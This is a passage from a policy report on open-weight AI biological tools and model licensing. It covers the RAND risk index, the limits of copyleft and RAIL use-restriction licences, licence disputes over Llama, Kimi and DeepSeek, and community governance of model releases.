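### Who publishes the riskiest biological tools

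Evo 2 and the language models are a few well-documented cases. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, covers many more. Its researchers identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment (Zakaria, 2026). They rated each tool on how useful its abilities would be for misuse and on how mature and available it was.

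| Rating | Number of tools | What the index recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | Action |
| Amber | 15 | Case-by-case follow-up |
| Neither | 29 | No immediate action |

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* explains that several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Eight of the 13 red tools are fully open source, which is the 61.5% of high-risk tools mentioned earlier.

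With so few tools, reclassifying one would change the percentage by almost eight points. Availability also counts towards the rating, so being open may make a tool more likely to be rated red. The index therefore does not prove that developers are especially likely to publish their most dangerous work. But anyone can already download at least eight advanced tools that experts consider a high priority.

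The index doesn't show how many of the eight came from nonprofits. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, notes that the index's 57 tools come from 24 countries but that the index does not name the tools. Withholding the names avoids giving attackers a list of tools to seek out, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing developers by legal form.

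The best available clue is a comment by a RAND researcher, quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that companies' biological tools are often proprietary and restricted. The researcher was more concerned about open tools from universities and research institutes. Cost is probably one reason for the difference. Zakaria notes that many biological tools need only modest computing and openly available data, so a small academic team can build one without investors who would want to sell access to it.

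### Did the absence of a profit motive lead to more caution?

As precautions, Arc gave up some of Evo 2's scientific value, and the Swiss project set up a review that could have stopped its model's release. But companies take similar precautions. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that filter harmful material from their training data, though none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Nvidia also helped build Evo 2 and offers it on its own platform, so Arc's caution cannot be credited to nonprofit status alone.

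Nonprofit and public developers have been more open about their safeguards. Arc's openness let other researchers test its exclusion and find a weakness that later developers can learn from, though they found it only after the weights were public. A company that keeps both its model and its methods private gives outsiders much less to check.

Companies, however, seem more likely to restrict their biological tools, probably because they want to sell them, and that protects the public whatever the motive. The nonprofit and public developers described here were all chosen because they published their weights, so their example cannot establish how often such organisations withhold a model, and there might be no record of a charity that quietly shelved a dangerous one.

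Having no profit motive seems to have made these developers willing to alter a model before publishing it, but there is little sign that it made them more willing to withhold one. For models as limited as Apertus 1.5, altering and testing may well be enough. A more capable successor to Evo 2 would need stronger protection than excluding data from training. Its developers should test how much of the missing ability further training restores. Before seeing the results, they should decide how much restored ability would stop them from publishing.

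## Copyleft: what the duty to share alike does and does not control

A developer that publishes a model must also choose its licence. Apertus carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a company may retrain it and sell the result under closed terms. The free-software movement uses copyleft, the duty to pass on a work under the same open terms, to prevent this.

### How the licence passes from one user to the next

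Copyright gives the author of a program the right to forbid other people from copying it, changing it or passing it on. A copyleft licence gives up most of that right and keeps enough of it to enforce a condition:

1. The author permits everyone to copy, change and pass on the program.
2. Anyone who passes it on must use the same licence and supply the source code, which is the form programmers edit.
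3. Each recipient gets the same permission directly from the original author, with the same condition.

Suppose Maria publishes a program under a copyleft licence, and Tom improves it and sells his version to a hospital. Tom can charge whatever he likes, but he must give the hospital his source code, and the hospital may give copies to anyone. If Tom refuses, he loses Maria's permission and infringes her copyright. She does not have to prove that he agreed to the licence, because without it he had no right to pass on the program.

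The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL), published by a charity, the Free Software Foundation. Anyone who gives another person a copy of a GPL program must share the source code. A company can therefore change a GPL program and let the public use it through a website without sharing the source code, because the users never receive a copy. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, closes this gap by requiring anyone who changes an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the source code free of charge.

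Neither the GPL nor the AGPL limits what people may use the program for. Both let a person make and run a changed version in private without any conditions. If someone passes on an AGPL program with an added rule against weapons work, recipients may delete the rule. The author cannot withdraw permission from a user who causes harm, because the permission is irrevocable for anyone who meets the licence's conditions, which do not include avoiding harm. The GPL could not add such a condition and remain an approved open-source licence, because, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the Open Source Initiative's standard rules out restrictions on fields of use.

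### Does copyright cover weights?

Copyleft applies only where copyright does. If nobody holds copyright in a model's weights, people can copy them without permission and ignore the conditions of a copyleft license.

Copyright may not cover model weights, mainly because it protects what people create, and no engineer chooses the individual weights. Developers choose the data, the design and the training method, but a court might not treat those choices as authorship of the resulting weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) classes weights as data, better suited to open-data licences than to software licences. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) found no agreement on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights.

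A developer could instead require each person to accept a contract to share improvements before they can download the model. But a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it, so it usually wouldn't bind someone who gets the files from a friend.

### When is a changed model still covered?

If copyright protects weights, a fine-tuned model probably counts as a modified version, because fine-tuning starts with the original weights and adjusts them. Distillation, which means asking a model many questions and training a new model on the answers, is harder to bring under the licence. The new model can acquire many of the old one's abilities without containing any of its weights. The AGPL covers a program's output only if the output is a copy or adaptation of the protected work, and most answers are not.

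Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* that software licences generally lack clear rules for training and combining models. They concluded that someone could turn a GPL-licensed model into a closed one without breaking the licence, and that the usual practice of offering models through a website avoids many of its duties. They had their own alternative to promote, a family of licences called ModelGo, which includes a copyleft version written for models.

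New licence wording may not be enough. When the Open Source Initiative reviewed the ModelGo licences, the open-source lawyer Pamela Chestek doubted that copyleft was workable for models, particularly with distillation and synthetic data, and warned that it could "easily become unmanageable" (Chestek 2025, *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*). This is a serious gap for a dangerous model, because a distilled version may keep the dangerous ability without the licence.

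### What is a model's source?

Copyleft requires people to share the source, which the AGPL defines as the "preferred form of the work for making modifications". For a model, the source might be the weights, since people who fine-tune a model edit them directly. But weights also resemble the finished file that a computer runs, so the source could instead be the training code and data that produced them.

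Inno3 takes the second view of models built into free software. inno3's *An "AI Model Component" Note for Open Source Licenses* proposes a statement that authors could attach to an existing copyleft licence. Under the June 2026 draft, anyone who passes on the program with its model must supply:

- the weights and a description of the model's design;
- the training code and settings;
- the training data, or enough information to assemble an equivalent set;
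- instructions for retraining or replacing the model.

The statement would not change the licence, and a judge could reject its interpretation, but it would make it harder for a company to claim that it had misunderstood the author. According to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, Masayuki Hatta's *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) goes further, arguing that copyleft relied on a stable link between source code and the program built from it. A model's behaviour also depends on data, settings and hardware, so Hatta proposes making the whole process repeatable.

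Requiring more disclosure helps people inspect a model, but it can also help attackers. Suppose a group fine-tunes a filtered language model on virology papers and distributes a program that includes it. Under inno3's interpretation, the group would have to give recipients either the papers or directions for assembling a similar collection. O'Brien and colleagues expected attackers to struggle to find this material.

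### What courts have decided

According to inno3's June 2026 account, no court has ruled on whether a model trained on copyleft material is a derivative work, meaning one that adapts an earlier work and so needs its author's permission. The closest important American ruling came after three writers sued Anthropic for training on their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that the training was "quintessentially transformative" and therefore fair use, which American law allows without the author's permission. Fortune (2025) reports that he did not excuse Anthropic's use of pirated copies to build a central library, and he ordered a trial on that question. Anthropic settled, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

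The ruling matters for copyleft because copyleft duties are conditions on a permission, and a developer that needs no permission to train on a program can ignore them. But one trial judge's decision about books does not settle the law for software, and lawsuits against Google, Meta, OpenAI and others were still pending when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the approval. The ruling also left open whether the developer owns copyright in the trained weights.

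Whether a copyleft licence on training data also covers the model may depend on how much of the data the model retains. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a programmer describes training a tiny model to memorise the 1994 Linux source code, which is under the GPL, and publishing the weights under the permissive MIT licence. The programmer calls the model a compressed copy of the code, and it is hard to see why training should remove the original licence. The case for applying the GPL is much weaker for a large model that retains little of any one program. The law blog TechnoLlama argues that training extracts statistical information and does not create a derivative work.

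Researchers at IViR, the University of Amsterdam's institute for information law, describe two options for people who share their work under share-alike terms. They can accept that copyright exceptions for training make those terms less important, or they can use their copyright, for example through the opt-out in EU law, to allow training only if developers share the resulting models.

### Carrying copyleft from training code to the model

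*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which would extend copyleft duties from code to generative models trained on it. The developer of such a model would have to make information about the model's design and training data freely available.

They evaluate the licence in three parts:

1. **Legal feasibility.** The licence would work under current copyright law only if training on the code is not fair use.
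2. **Policy justification.** They compare the reasons for copyleft in ordinary software with the reasons for it in AI.
3. **Benefits and risks.** Programmers would have more control over their work, and developers would have more reason to build open models. It would also be harder to advertise a model as open while keeping important parts closed. Against this, open AI carries a greater risk of misuse than ordinary open software.

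The first condition is hard to meet, because Alsup's reasoning would defeat the licence if courts applied it to code. Inno3 also objects that the licence might impose terms on works independent of the program it covers, which the standard definition of open source does not allow.

Shanklin and colleagues concede the problem of misuse. Their 2025 preprint refers to "direct misuse", and both it and the published article conclude that the licence needs regulation alongside it. Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* gives rules against manipulative or deceptive uses as examples of such regulation. These rules could deter a company from selling a misleading chatbot, but they would do little about a published model that helps someone make a pathogen. To address that risk, a regulator would have to examine the model before the duty to share took effect and be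 able to suspend the duty.

The proposal also leaves an important choice to people who know nothing about the finished model. A programmer who publishes a sorting routine cannot foresee that a company will use it, with millions of other files, to train a model that can attack computer networks. The company could leave the covered code out of its training data, but would have to find that code first. Inno3 cites research that found about 16 million strong-copyleft notices among 171 million comments at the tops of files in AI training datasets. Those notices are for existing licences and would not trigger the new one, but their number suggests how much sorting a developer might face if many programmers adopted it.

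### The request to Anthropic

In March 2026 the Free Software Foundation asked Anthropic to voluntarily do much of what contextual copyleft would require. The foundation had received a settlement notice in the writers' lawsuit because Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a book about the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* explains that the foundation owns the copyright and lets anyone use the book for any purpose. The book's licence, the GNU Free Documentation License, also requires derivative works to remain free, according to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026).

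The foundation urged Anthropic and similar developers to "share complete training inputs with every user", along with the complete model, its training settings and the software's source code. The statement quoted by Slashdot is a request, although the article's headline is *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. A demand for compliance would have a weak legal basis, because Alsup had already found training on books to be fair use.

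The request also shows how software freedom can conflict with safety. If Anthropic had shared complete models with every user, it would have lost control over who could use Claude Opus 4.6, and it could not confidently rule out that this model could help states develop weapons of mass destruction. Under the foundation's principle, access to a model is a user's right, so the model's danger is no reason to withhold it. Someone can reasonably accept that principle for a text editor and reject it for a model that might help cause mass casualties.

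### Three people change the same model

Suppose a charity publishes a model that predicts how viruses mutate. To give copyleft its best chance, assume that copyright protects the weights, that a fine-tuned model is a modified version, and that the source includes the weights. Three users then fine-tune the model:

- a man working alone makes it better at suggesting mutations that evade vaccines;
- a company improves it for vaccine makers and sells access through a website;
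- a university improves it and uploads the new weights for anyone to download.

| User | Duties under the GPL | Duties under the AGPL |
|---|---|---|
| Private misuser | None | None |
| Hosting company | None | Offer every user the source of its version, free of charge |
| Redistributor (the university) | Supply the source, keep the same licence, mark the changes and add no restrictions | The same |

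Someone who misuses the model privately has no duty to share anything, because he does not pass the model on. He can rent computers to run it, as long as the rental firm uses the copy only on his behalf. If he gave a copy to an accomplice, the licence would require him to supply the source too, which would only help the accomplice. The charity could not use the licence to stop him, even if his plans were criminal.

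The hosting company keeps control of its improved version under the GPL. Under the AGPL it can still choose its customers, but each one has a right to the improved weights and may publish them, so a single careless or hostile customer can end the company's control.

The university has to share under either licence, but only with people who receive its version. If it leaves out the source, the charity can demand that it comply. If this is the university's first violation and it corrects it within 30 days of the charity's notice, it keeps its permission. It could do this by supplying the source or by stopping distribution of the model. Neither would recover copies that other people already have, and those people would keep their own rights to use them.

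Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that notices attached to models reached the final application in only 5.75% of cases, so many users may never learn which terms apply. Copyright owners usually bring the lawsuits, but *Empowering users of GPL software* (Edge, 2021) describes one that a charity brought against the television maker Vizio on behalf of people who owned its televisions. Even if customers can enforce the GPL, their claim is to source code, which would not help the victim of an attack.

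### When the improved version is dangerous

Now suppose that, before uploading its version of the model, the university discovers that this version is extremely good at finding mutations that evade existing vaccines. Three vaccine laboratories could make good use of it, but the university does not want anyone else to have it.

Copyleft does not force the university to publish the model. The university can keep it on its own computers and let only its staff use it. It can also obey a government order not to publish, because under both licences anyone who cannot meet both the licence's terms and another legal obligation must not pass on the work at all.

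If the university sends copies of the model to the three laboratories, it cannot make them promise to keep it secret, because that would be a further restriction. Each laboratory could lawfully publish the weights, although it would not have to. Under the GPL, the university can avoid this by hosting the model instead of sending copies. Under the AGPL, each laboratory could demand the weights even of a hosted model and then publish them, so the university must either withhold a useful tool from vaccine makers or give up legal control over where it goes. Managed access would be the sensible choice here, but under the AGPL it works only if all three laboratories choose not to share the weights.

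The university could ask the charity for separate permission to share the model confidentially. That permission is easy to get if the charity owns all the copyright, but much harder if two hundred volunteers own parts of it. The charity could also add an exception when it first publishes the model, because the GPL and AGPL allow authors to make exceptions to their conditions. For example, it could waive the duty to share any version that an independent reviewer finds dangerous.

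Without the reviewer, a company could claim that its improved version was dangerous just to avoid sharing it. The exception would also be easy to undo, because anyone who passes on a copy may remove added exceptions, and later users of that copy would then have the ordinary duty to share.

### What copyleft offers safety

Copyleft can make changed models easier to inspect. Under a permissive licence, a company may fine-tune a public model and distribute the result without explaining what it did. If copyleft applies and training code and data information count as source, the company's customers can check whether it added back material that the original developer excluded. Customers learn much less if only the weights count as source. Permissively licensed models can be just as open, but only if the company chooses to explain its changes.

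Copyleft also helps repairs spread. If a hosting company retrains an AGPL model to stop it from writing insecure code, the company must offer the corrected version to users, who can study the repair and pass it on. This helps prevent accidental harm, since most people want software that works properly, but it does not protect against someone who prefers the faulty version.

Copyleft's most distinctive benefit is stopping companies from taking a shared model, improving it and distributing the result under closed terms. This partly addresses the worry that a few companies will control the best AI. The AGPL addresses it more fully than the GPL because it also covers hosted services, but this makes managed access harder. Neither licence prevents a company from training its own model.

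The benefit is small for now because few developers use copyleft for models. *Unlocking the Weights*, a business guide from the law firm Cooley, notes that companies only occasionally encounter copyleft terms in open-weight licences and that these terms may conflict with their wish to keep code secret. A company that dislikes the terms can choose a capable model under a permissive licence, such as GLM-5.2. Copyleft is therefore most useful to developers who have already judged a model safe to publish and want other people's improvements to remain public too.

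## Licences that forbid harmful uses

Use-restricting licences let anyone have a model but forbid certain uses of it, whereas copyleft puts no limit on use. Volunteers from several universities created the main family, Responsible AI Licences (RAIL). Their website, Responsible AI Licenses, explains that developers who publish their work give up control over how people apply it, which can create a moral dilemma for them and discourage them from sharing it.

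### How the bans pass from one user to the next

The most open version, OpenRAIL, lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying a fee. In return, they must accept a list of forbidden uses and impose it on anyone they pass the model to.

Suppose a charity publishes a protein-design model under an OpenRAIL licence that forbids weapons work. A company fine-tunes the model and sells a copy to a laboratory. The company can charge what it likes and keep its training data secret, but its contract with the laboratory must contain the ban. Under one version of the licence, which AboutCode reproduces in its licence database, the restrictions "MUST be included as an enforceable provision" in any later agreement about the model. The company must also give the laboratory a copy of the original licence and mark the files it changed.

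This borrows copyleft's method of inheritance but uses it to pass on prohibitions instead of freedoms.

| Terms | Forbidden uses | Duty when passing on a changed model | Must the source be shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT (permissive) | None | Keep the notices | No |
| GPL (copyleft) | None | Use the same licence | Yes |
| OpenRAIL | Those on the list | Repeat the list and supply the licence | No |
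| Llama 3.1 licence | Those in Meta's policy | Pass on Meta's terms, with its name and notices | No |

The lists of banned uses vary between licences. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online tool that builds a licence from ten compulsory bans and fifteen optional ones. The compulsory bans cover uses including discrimination, deliberate disinformation, medical advice from unaccredited systems, and "weaponry or warfare".

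People made 308 licences with the tool in its first 14 months. Only 19% of these included the optional ban on malware, and 17% included the ban on building military or nuclear weapons. McDuff and colleagues suggest that users found it hard to imagine a text generator causing death or injury. Such harm is easier to imagine now, because models can break into company networks. None of the 25 bans mentions pathogens, although the one on weaponry would presumably cover a biological weapon.

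### Company policies

An acceptable use policy is a company's list of forbidden uses. A company can enforce its policy on a hosted model by cutting off a customer, but for published weights it has only its legal rights, which depend on how it attached the policy to the model.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study that used several open-weight models, notes that the Llama 3.1 licence incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy by reference, so breaking the policy also breaks the licence. This works much like RAIL, except that Meta wrote the terms for its own models and added commercial conditions.

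Other companies publish a usage policy separately from the licence. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models but releases most of the models under Apache 2.0, which allows any use. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, the models' description pages do not mention the policy. American courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that the user never clearly accepted. A Qwen user who breaks the policy could therefore argue that the licence allowed the use and that they were never told of any other rules.

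### How many models carry such terms

McDuff and colleagues also examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1%, or roughly 79,000, had use restrictions, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The restricted group includes models under company terms such as Llama's as well as those under RAIL licences.

It is hard to tell whether these terms are becoming more common. An earlier paper, *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary…* (McDuff and others, 2024), counted about 41,700 models under RAIL in January 2024, when such licences covered more than 20% of the total. The number has since grown, but the share may have fallen. Another count, from April 2025, put the share at 19%, so much of the apparent decline could come from differences in how researchers classify licences.

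*Current Model Cards* reports that 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had an acceptable use policy. Use restrictions are therefore common enough to matter, but anyone who dislikes them can easily find a capable model without them.

Some developers have changed their minds about use restrictions. DeepSeek published its V3 model with use restrictions in December 2024, then released an improved version under the MIT licence in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license*, 2025). The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion went from a restrictive licence to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues think developers care about misuse but are unsure about clauses that no court has tested.

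### Do the bans survive copying?

If copyright does not protect weights, a licence that restricts their use works only as a contract. Each person who passes the model on can bind the next user with a new agreement, but if one person leaves out the bans, later users who get the model through that person may not have agreed to them.

There is good evidence that some developers leave out use restrictions when they release derived models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of models on Hugging Face, each consisting of a model and a version derived from it. The licence differed in 15% of pairs, and the changes were usually from stricter terms to looser ones. Models derived from Google's Gemma most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, even though Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derived model to include them. The researchers concluded that pressure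 towards openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. Only 0.4% of the links from models with machine-learning licences (the category that includes RAIL) led to projects with the same kind of licence. Overall, 35.5% of links conflicted with the model's terms, and in most of these a project with a permissive licence used a model with use restrictions.

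These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. The researchers checked that a project's code loaded the model, but many such programs download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. The user then gets it from its original page, with the original terms, and the program's author may not have passed the model on. Even so, a user who reads only the program's licence would not learn of the bans.

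Many people who publish models do not attach the licence. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains involving 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. Each chain links a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. The researchers selected the chains in which all three items had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD label, and searched the files for the licence text and a copyright notice.

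| Item | Number checked | No full licence text | Both text and copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 96.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 95.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 8.1% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, only seven had both the text and the notice. The researchers think much of the difference comes from the websites. Programmers on GitHub, where the applications came from, usually add a licence file, whereas Hugging Face encourages people to choose a label for the model's description page.

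The audit covered only permissive licences, so it does not show how often RAIL texts are missing. A missing text matters more for RAIL because developers cannot tell from the label "OpenRAIL" which uses a licence forbids, whereas most know roughly what "MIT" allows. Hugging Face could help by refusing to publish a model with a use-restricting licence until the uploader attaches the full text.

### What the bans can achieve

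People with something to lose are the most likely to obey a ban. Suppose a security company wants to build a product that spies on journalists' phones, and the best available model has a licence that forbids malware. Even if the model's developer never wins a lawsuit, the company's lawyers may advise against using the model, investors may ask about it, and large customers may refuse to buy a product built in breach of a licence.

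A ban can also set a norm, particularly among researchers and engineers who want to know what their colleagues consider acceptable. Governments can encourage this. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licence "does not allow unethical usage", according to McDuff and colleagues.

These licences give websites that host models clearer grounds for removing a model. If someone uploads a version of a model and advertises it for making ransomware, the original developer can tell Hugging Face that the uploader has broken the licence. Under the MIT licence, the developer would have to rely on the website's own rules or the criminal law. Removal at least makes the model harder to find.

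A ban may also affect who is liable for harm. A developer could argue that a customer who ignored a clear prohibition should be held responsible. But the ban could also be used against the developer, because a licence that forbids making pathogens is evidence that the developer knew the model might help someone make one.

### Objections and replies

Criminals ignore licences, and someone willing to risk the criminal penalties for mass murder will also risk the much lighter threat of a claim for breach of contract. Supporters can reply that much harmful use comes from businesses and public bodies, which do care about their legal position. This is a good reason for licences to ban discrimination or intrusive surveillance, but a poor reason to rely on a licence when the main danger is a terrorist with a pathogen.

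Breaches are also hard to detect. McDuff and colleagues, who support these licences, write that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". Code scanners can detect that a company uses a model, but not what it uses the model for. The researchers hope that fingerprints (hidden features that identify a model) and watermarks (hidden patterns in its output) will help, along with a public system for reporting violations. These methods could expose a company that sells a forbidden service, but would rarely expose someone who runs the model at home and publishes nothing.

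Some bans are so vague that an honest user cannot tell what they cover. One of the optional clauses forbids use "in connection with any activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm", which, read literally, would rule out helping a surgeon or planning an ambulance route. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) wondered how far one RAIL licence was meant to act against unethical uses and how far it was meant only to express concern about them.

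McDuff and colleagues argue that standard wording would help, citing similar clauses in many existing licences and a recent standard from the engineering association IEEE. Standard wording would spare lawyers from interpreting a new list for every model, but wide adoption would not make a vague clause clearer. For a dual-use model, a short clause that forbids helping to make or spread biological weapons would be clearer than a long list of social harms.

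A more serious problem is that a developer normally learns of a breach after it has happened, when the usual remedies are to end the user's permission, seek a court order or claim damages. *Current Model Cards* suggests acting earlier by making people acknowledge the rules before they download a model, as Apertus does, and by letting websites remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These steps may stop a careless user, but against a determined one the developer has only the later remedies, which cannot undo harm such as a pandemic.

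The bans may also deter people who would do good. A military hospital that wants to use a protein model to develop an antidote to nerve gas might worry that this counts as "warfare". Even harmless research can involve a lot of checking. *The Truth Was Never Gone* used models from four families, with four different sets of terms to keep track of.

*Current Model Cards* replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty because researchers can see what they are allowed to do, but a licence has this benefit only if its rules are clear. A developer could also exempt defensive and medical research, but a misuser could then claim to be doing such research, and someone would have to check. The developer of a freely downloadable model cannot check these claims before people download it.

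### The quarrel with the free-software movement

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation declared RAIL "nonfree and unethical". The foundation holds that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, so a licence that bans any purpose, even a terrible one, is nonfree. It had already rejected the Llama 3.1 licence in January 2025.

In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses…* (2026), the foundation also objects that RAIL does not require developers to share the training data, settings, trained model or source code, all of which it thinks users need to control their own computing. A company can therefore advertise its model as responsible while keeping power over the people who use it. The foundation argues that use restrictions can keep people from using a program for the common good. It recommends copyleft, public support for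 free software, and organisations with enough money to enforce copyleft.

The complaint about power is fair, because a use-restricting licence lets one developer decide what everyone else may do, and the developer may choose the restrictions to suit itself. But the foundation's remedies address unfree software, and sharing a dangerous model more completely does nothing to stop someone from using it to make a pathogen.

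McDuff and colleagues say it is "obvious" that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms of free software, and they acknowledge justified fears that such licences could slow research or cause confusion. They think developers should be allowed, but not required, to restrict use. A developer who would otherwise keep a model private might publish it under RAIL, which would give users more freedom than before, though less than the foundation wants.

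*On the emerging landscape of open AI*, an essay on the Open Source Initiative's website, asked whether to "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open", which the Initiative's 2024 definition does not do.

A programmer who merges GPL code with code under a RAIL licence cannot lawfully publish the result as a single program without separate permission from one of the copyright owners. RAIL requires the programmer to pass on its bans on harmful uses, but the GPL forbids adding restrictions to those it already contains. A GPL program that works alongside a separate RAIL model may avoid the problem.

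Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends copyleft, similarly thought that earlier licences with ethical conditions were not really compatible with copyleft, though he sympathised with their goals. According to LWN's *Kuhn*, he was writing soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when some activists wanted free-software licences to forbid use by Vladimir Putin.

### Llama and China's military

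In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the military's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work and called it ChatBIT. This is the best-known reported breach of a model's use restrictions. Meta's policy forbade military use, and the company said any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

Meta could do little else, because it could not switch off the researchers' copy and a lawsuit against a foreign army's scientists was unlikely to succeed. Outsiders also seem to have learned of ChatBIT only because its makers described it in an academic paper, and a group that wanted to hide its work could have chosen not to publish.

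A few days after the report, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. A company can make exceptions to its own bans, and Meta's ban on military use now depended on whose military was using the model. Neither Llama's users nor the public had a vote on this exception, though some people will think it sensible.

### The Kimi and DeepSeek disputes

Two disputes in March 2026 show when people pay attention to licence terms, though both were about credit for a model rather than harm. Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's licence was the MIT licence plus one condition for products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the version for the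 original K2, which required such products to "prominently display" the model's name.

Cursor's reported revenue exceeded the limit, and Moonshot at first raised concerns about a breach, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor's Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. Moonshot then said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. A separate agreement like this can replace the public terms, so there may have been no breach. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model…* (2026) reports that a Cursor co-founder still called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time.

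The matter took about two days to resolve and did not go to court. Cursor had a public product, a reputation and a business relationship with the model's supplier, and Moonshot's engineers knew enough to recognise their own model.

The DeepSeek dispute began two days before Composer 2's launch, when the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 and presented it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Within hours, developers found DeepSeek's name in one of the model's configuration files, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). Rakuten had credited "the best from the open source community" in its launch announcement.

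Rakuten's duties depended on which version of DeepSeek V3 it had used. Under the MIT licence of March 2025, it only had to keep DeepSeek's copyright and licence notice. Under the original terms, it would also have had to pass on the use restrictions. Rakuten released its model under Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions, so if the model was based on the original version, its licence would not have told users about them. The public argument was about national pride and proper credit, so a missing ban on harmful use could easily have gone unnoticed.

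In both disputes, people could compare a public product with a known model, which they could not have done with a private copy that someone was using to plan an attack.

Moonshot's next licence, for Kimi K3, may be more useful for safety, although its purpose appears to be commercial. Since July 2026, a company that offers the model as a hosted service must make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison notes that the model's files take up 1.56 terabytes, so most people will have to use it through a host. Moonshot could use these agreements to require hosts to watch for attempts to build weapons or attack networks and to cut off those users. This would affect many misusers who would ignore a licence, but not those who can run the model on their own machines.

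## Community decision-making, and the problem that anyone can release alone

Llama's users had no say in Meta's ban on military use or in its later exception. Community governance would change that, but "the community" can mean at least four groups with very different powers.

| Community | Example | Who decides | What binds them | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A project's contributors | BigScience | Participants, by discussion | A shared charter | Everyone outside the project |
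| A scientific field | Protein designers | Each researcher, by signing or not | Their reputation | The public |
| A website's users | Hugging Face | The company's staff, often after complaints | The site's rules | People who don't use the site |
| The public | Meta's Community Forum | A sample of citizens, who only advise | Nothing | Most people at risk |

### Contributors: how BigScience chose BLOOM's terms

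BigScience, an unincorporated research workshop of hundreds of researchers, trained the BLOOM language model with computing paid for by a French public grant and released it in July 2022. *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the project, describes an ethical charter that guided work on the data and the model. BigScience collected participants' opinions and aimed for consensus, and experts in ethics and law then made the final revision of the charter.

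According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, participants in the BLOOM project wanted to share the model but were reluctant to enable some uses, either because it was technically unsuited to them or for ethical and legal reasons. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the banned uses were based on the model's documentation, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the EU's draft AI law.

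Even a large group can overlook something. When yjernite invited comments on the finished license text in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one researcher objected to a clause requiring people to disclose that the model's output was machine-generated. The clause would have affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

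BigScience is good evidence that a large, loosely organised project can agree on terms. We can infer little from it about whether contributors would refuse to publish a dangerous model, because they had joined a project whose purpose was to publish a model. People who have spent a year building something together will be reluctant to shelve it, and the strangers who might suffer from its misuse have no part in the decision.

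### A scientific field: the protein designers' commitments

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a meeting on AI safety, which led to a public statement the following March, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024). More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries joined at the start, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By April 2025, 186 people had signed it.

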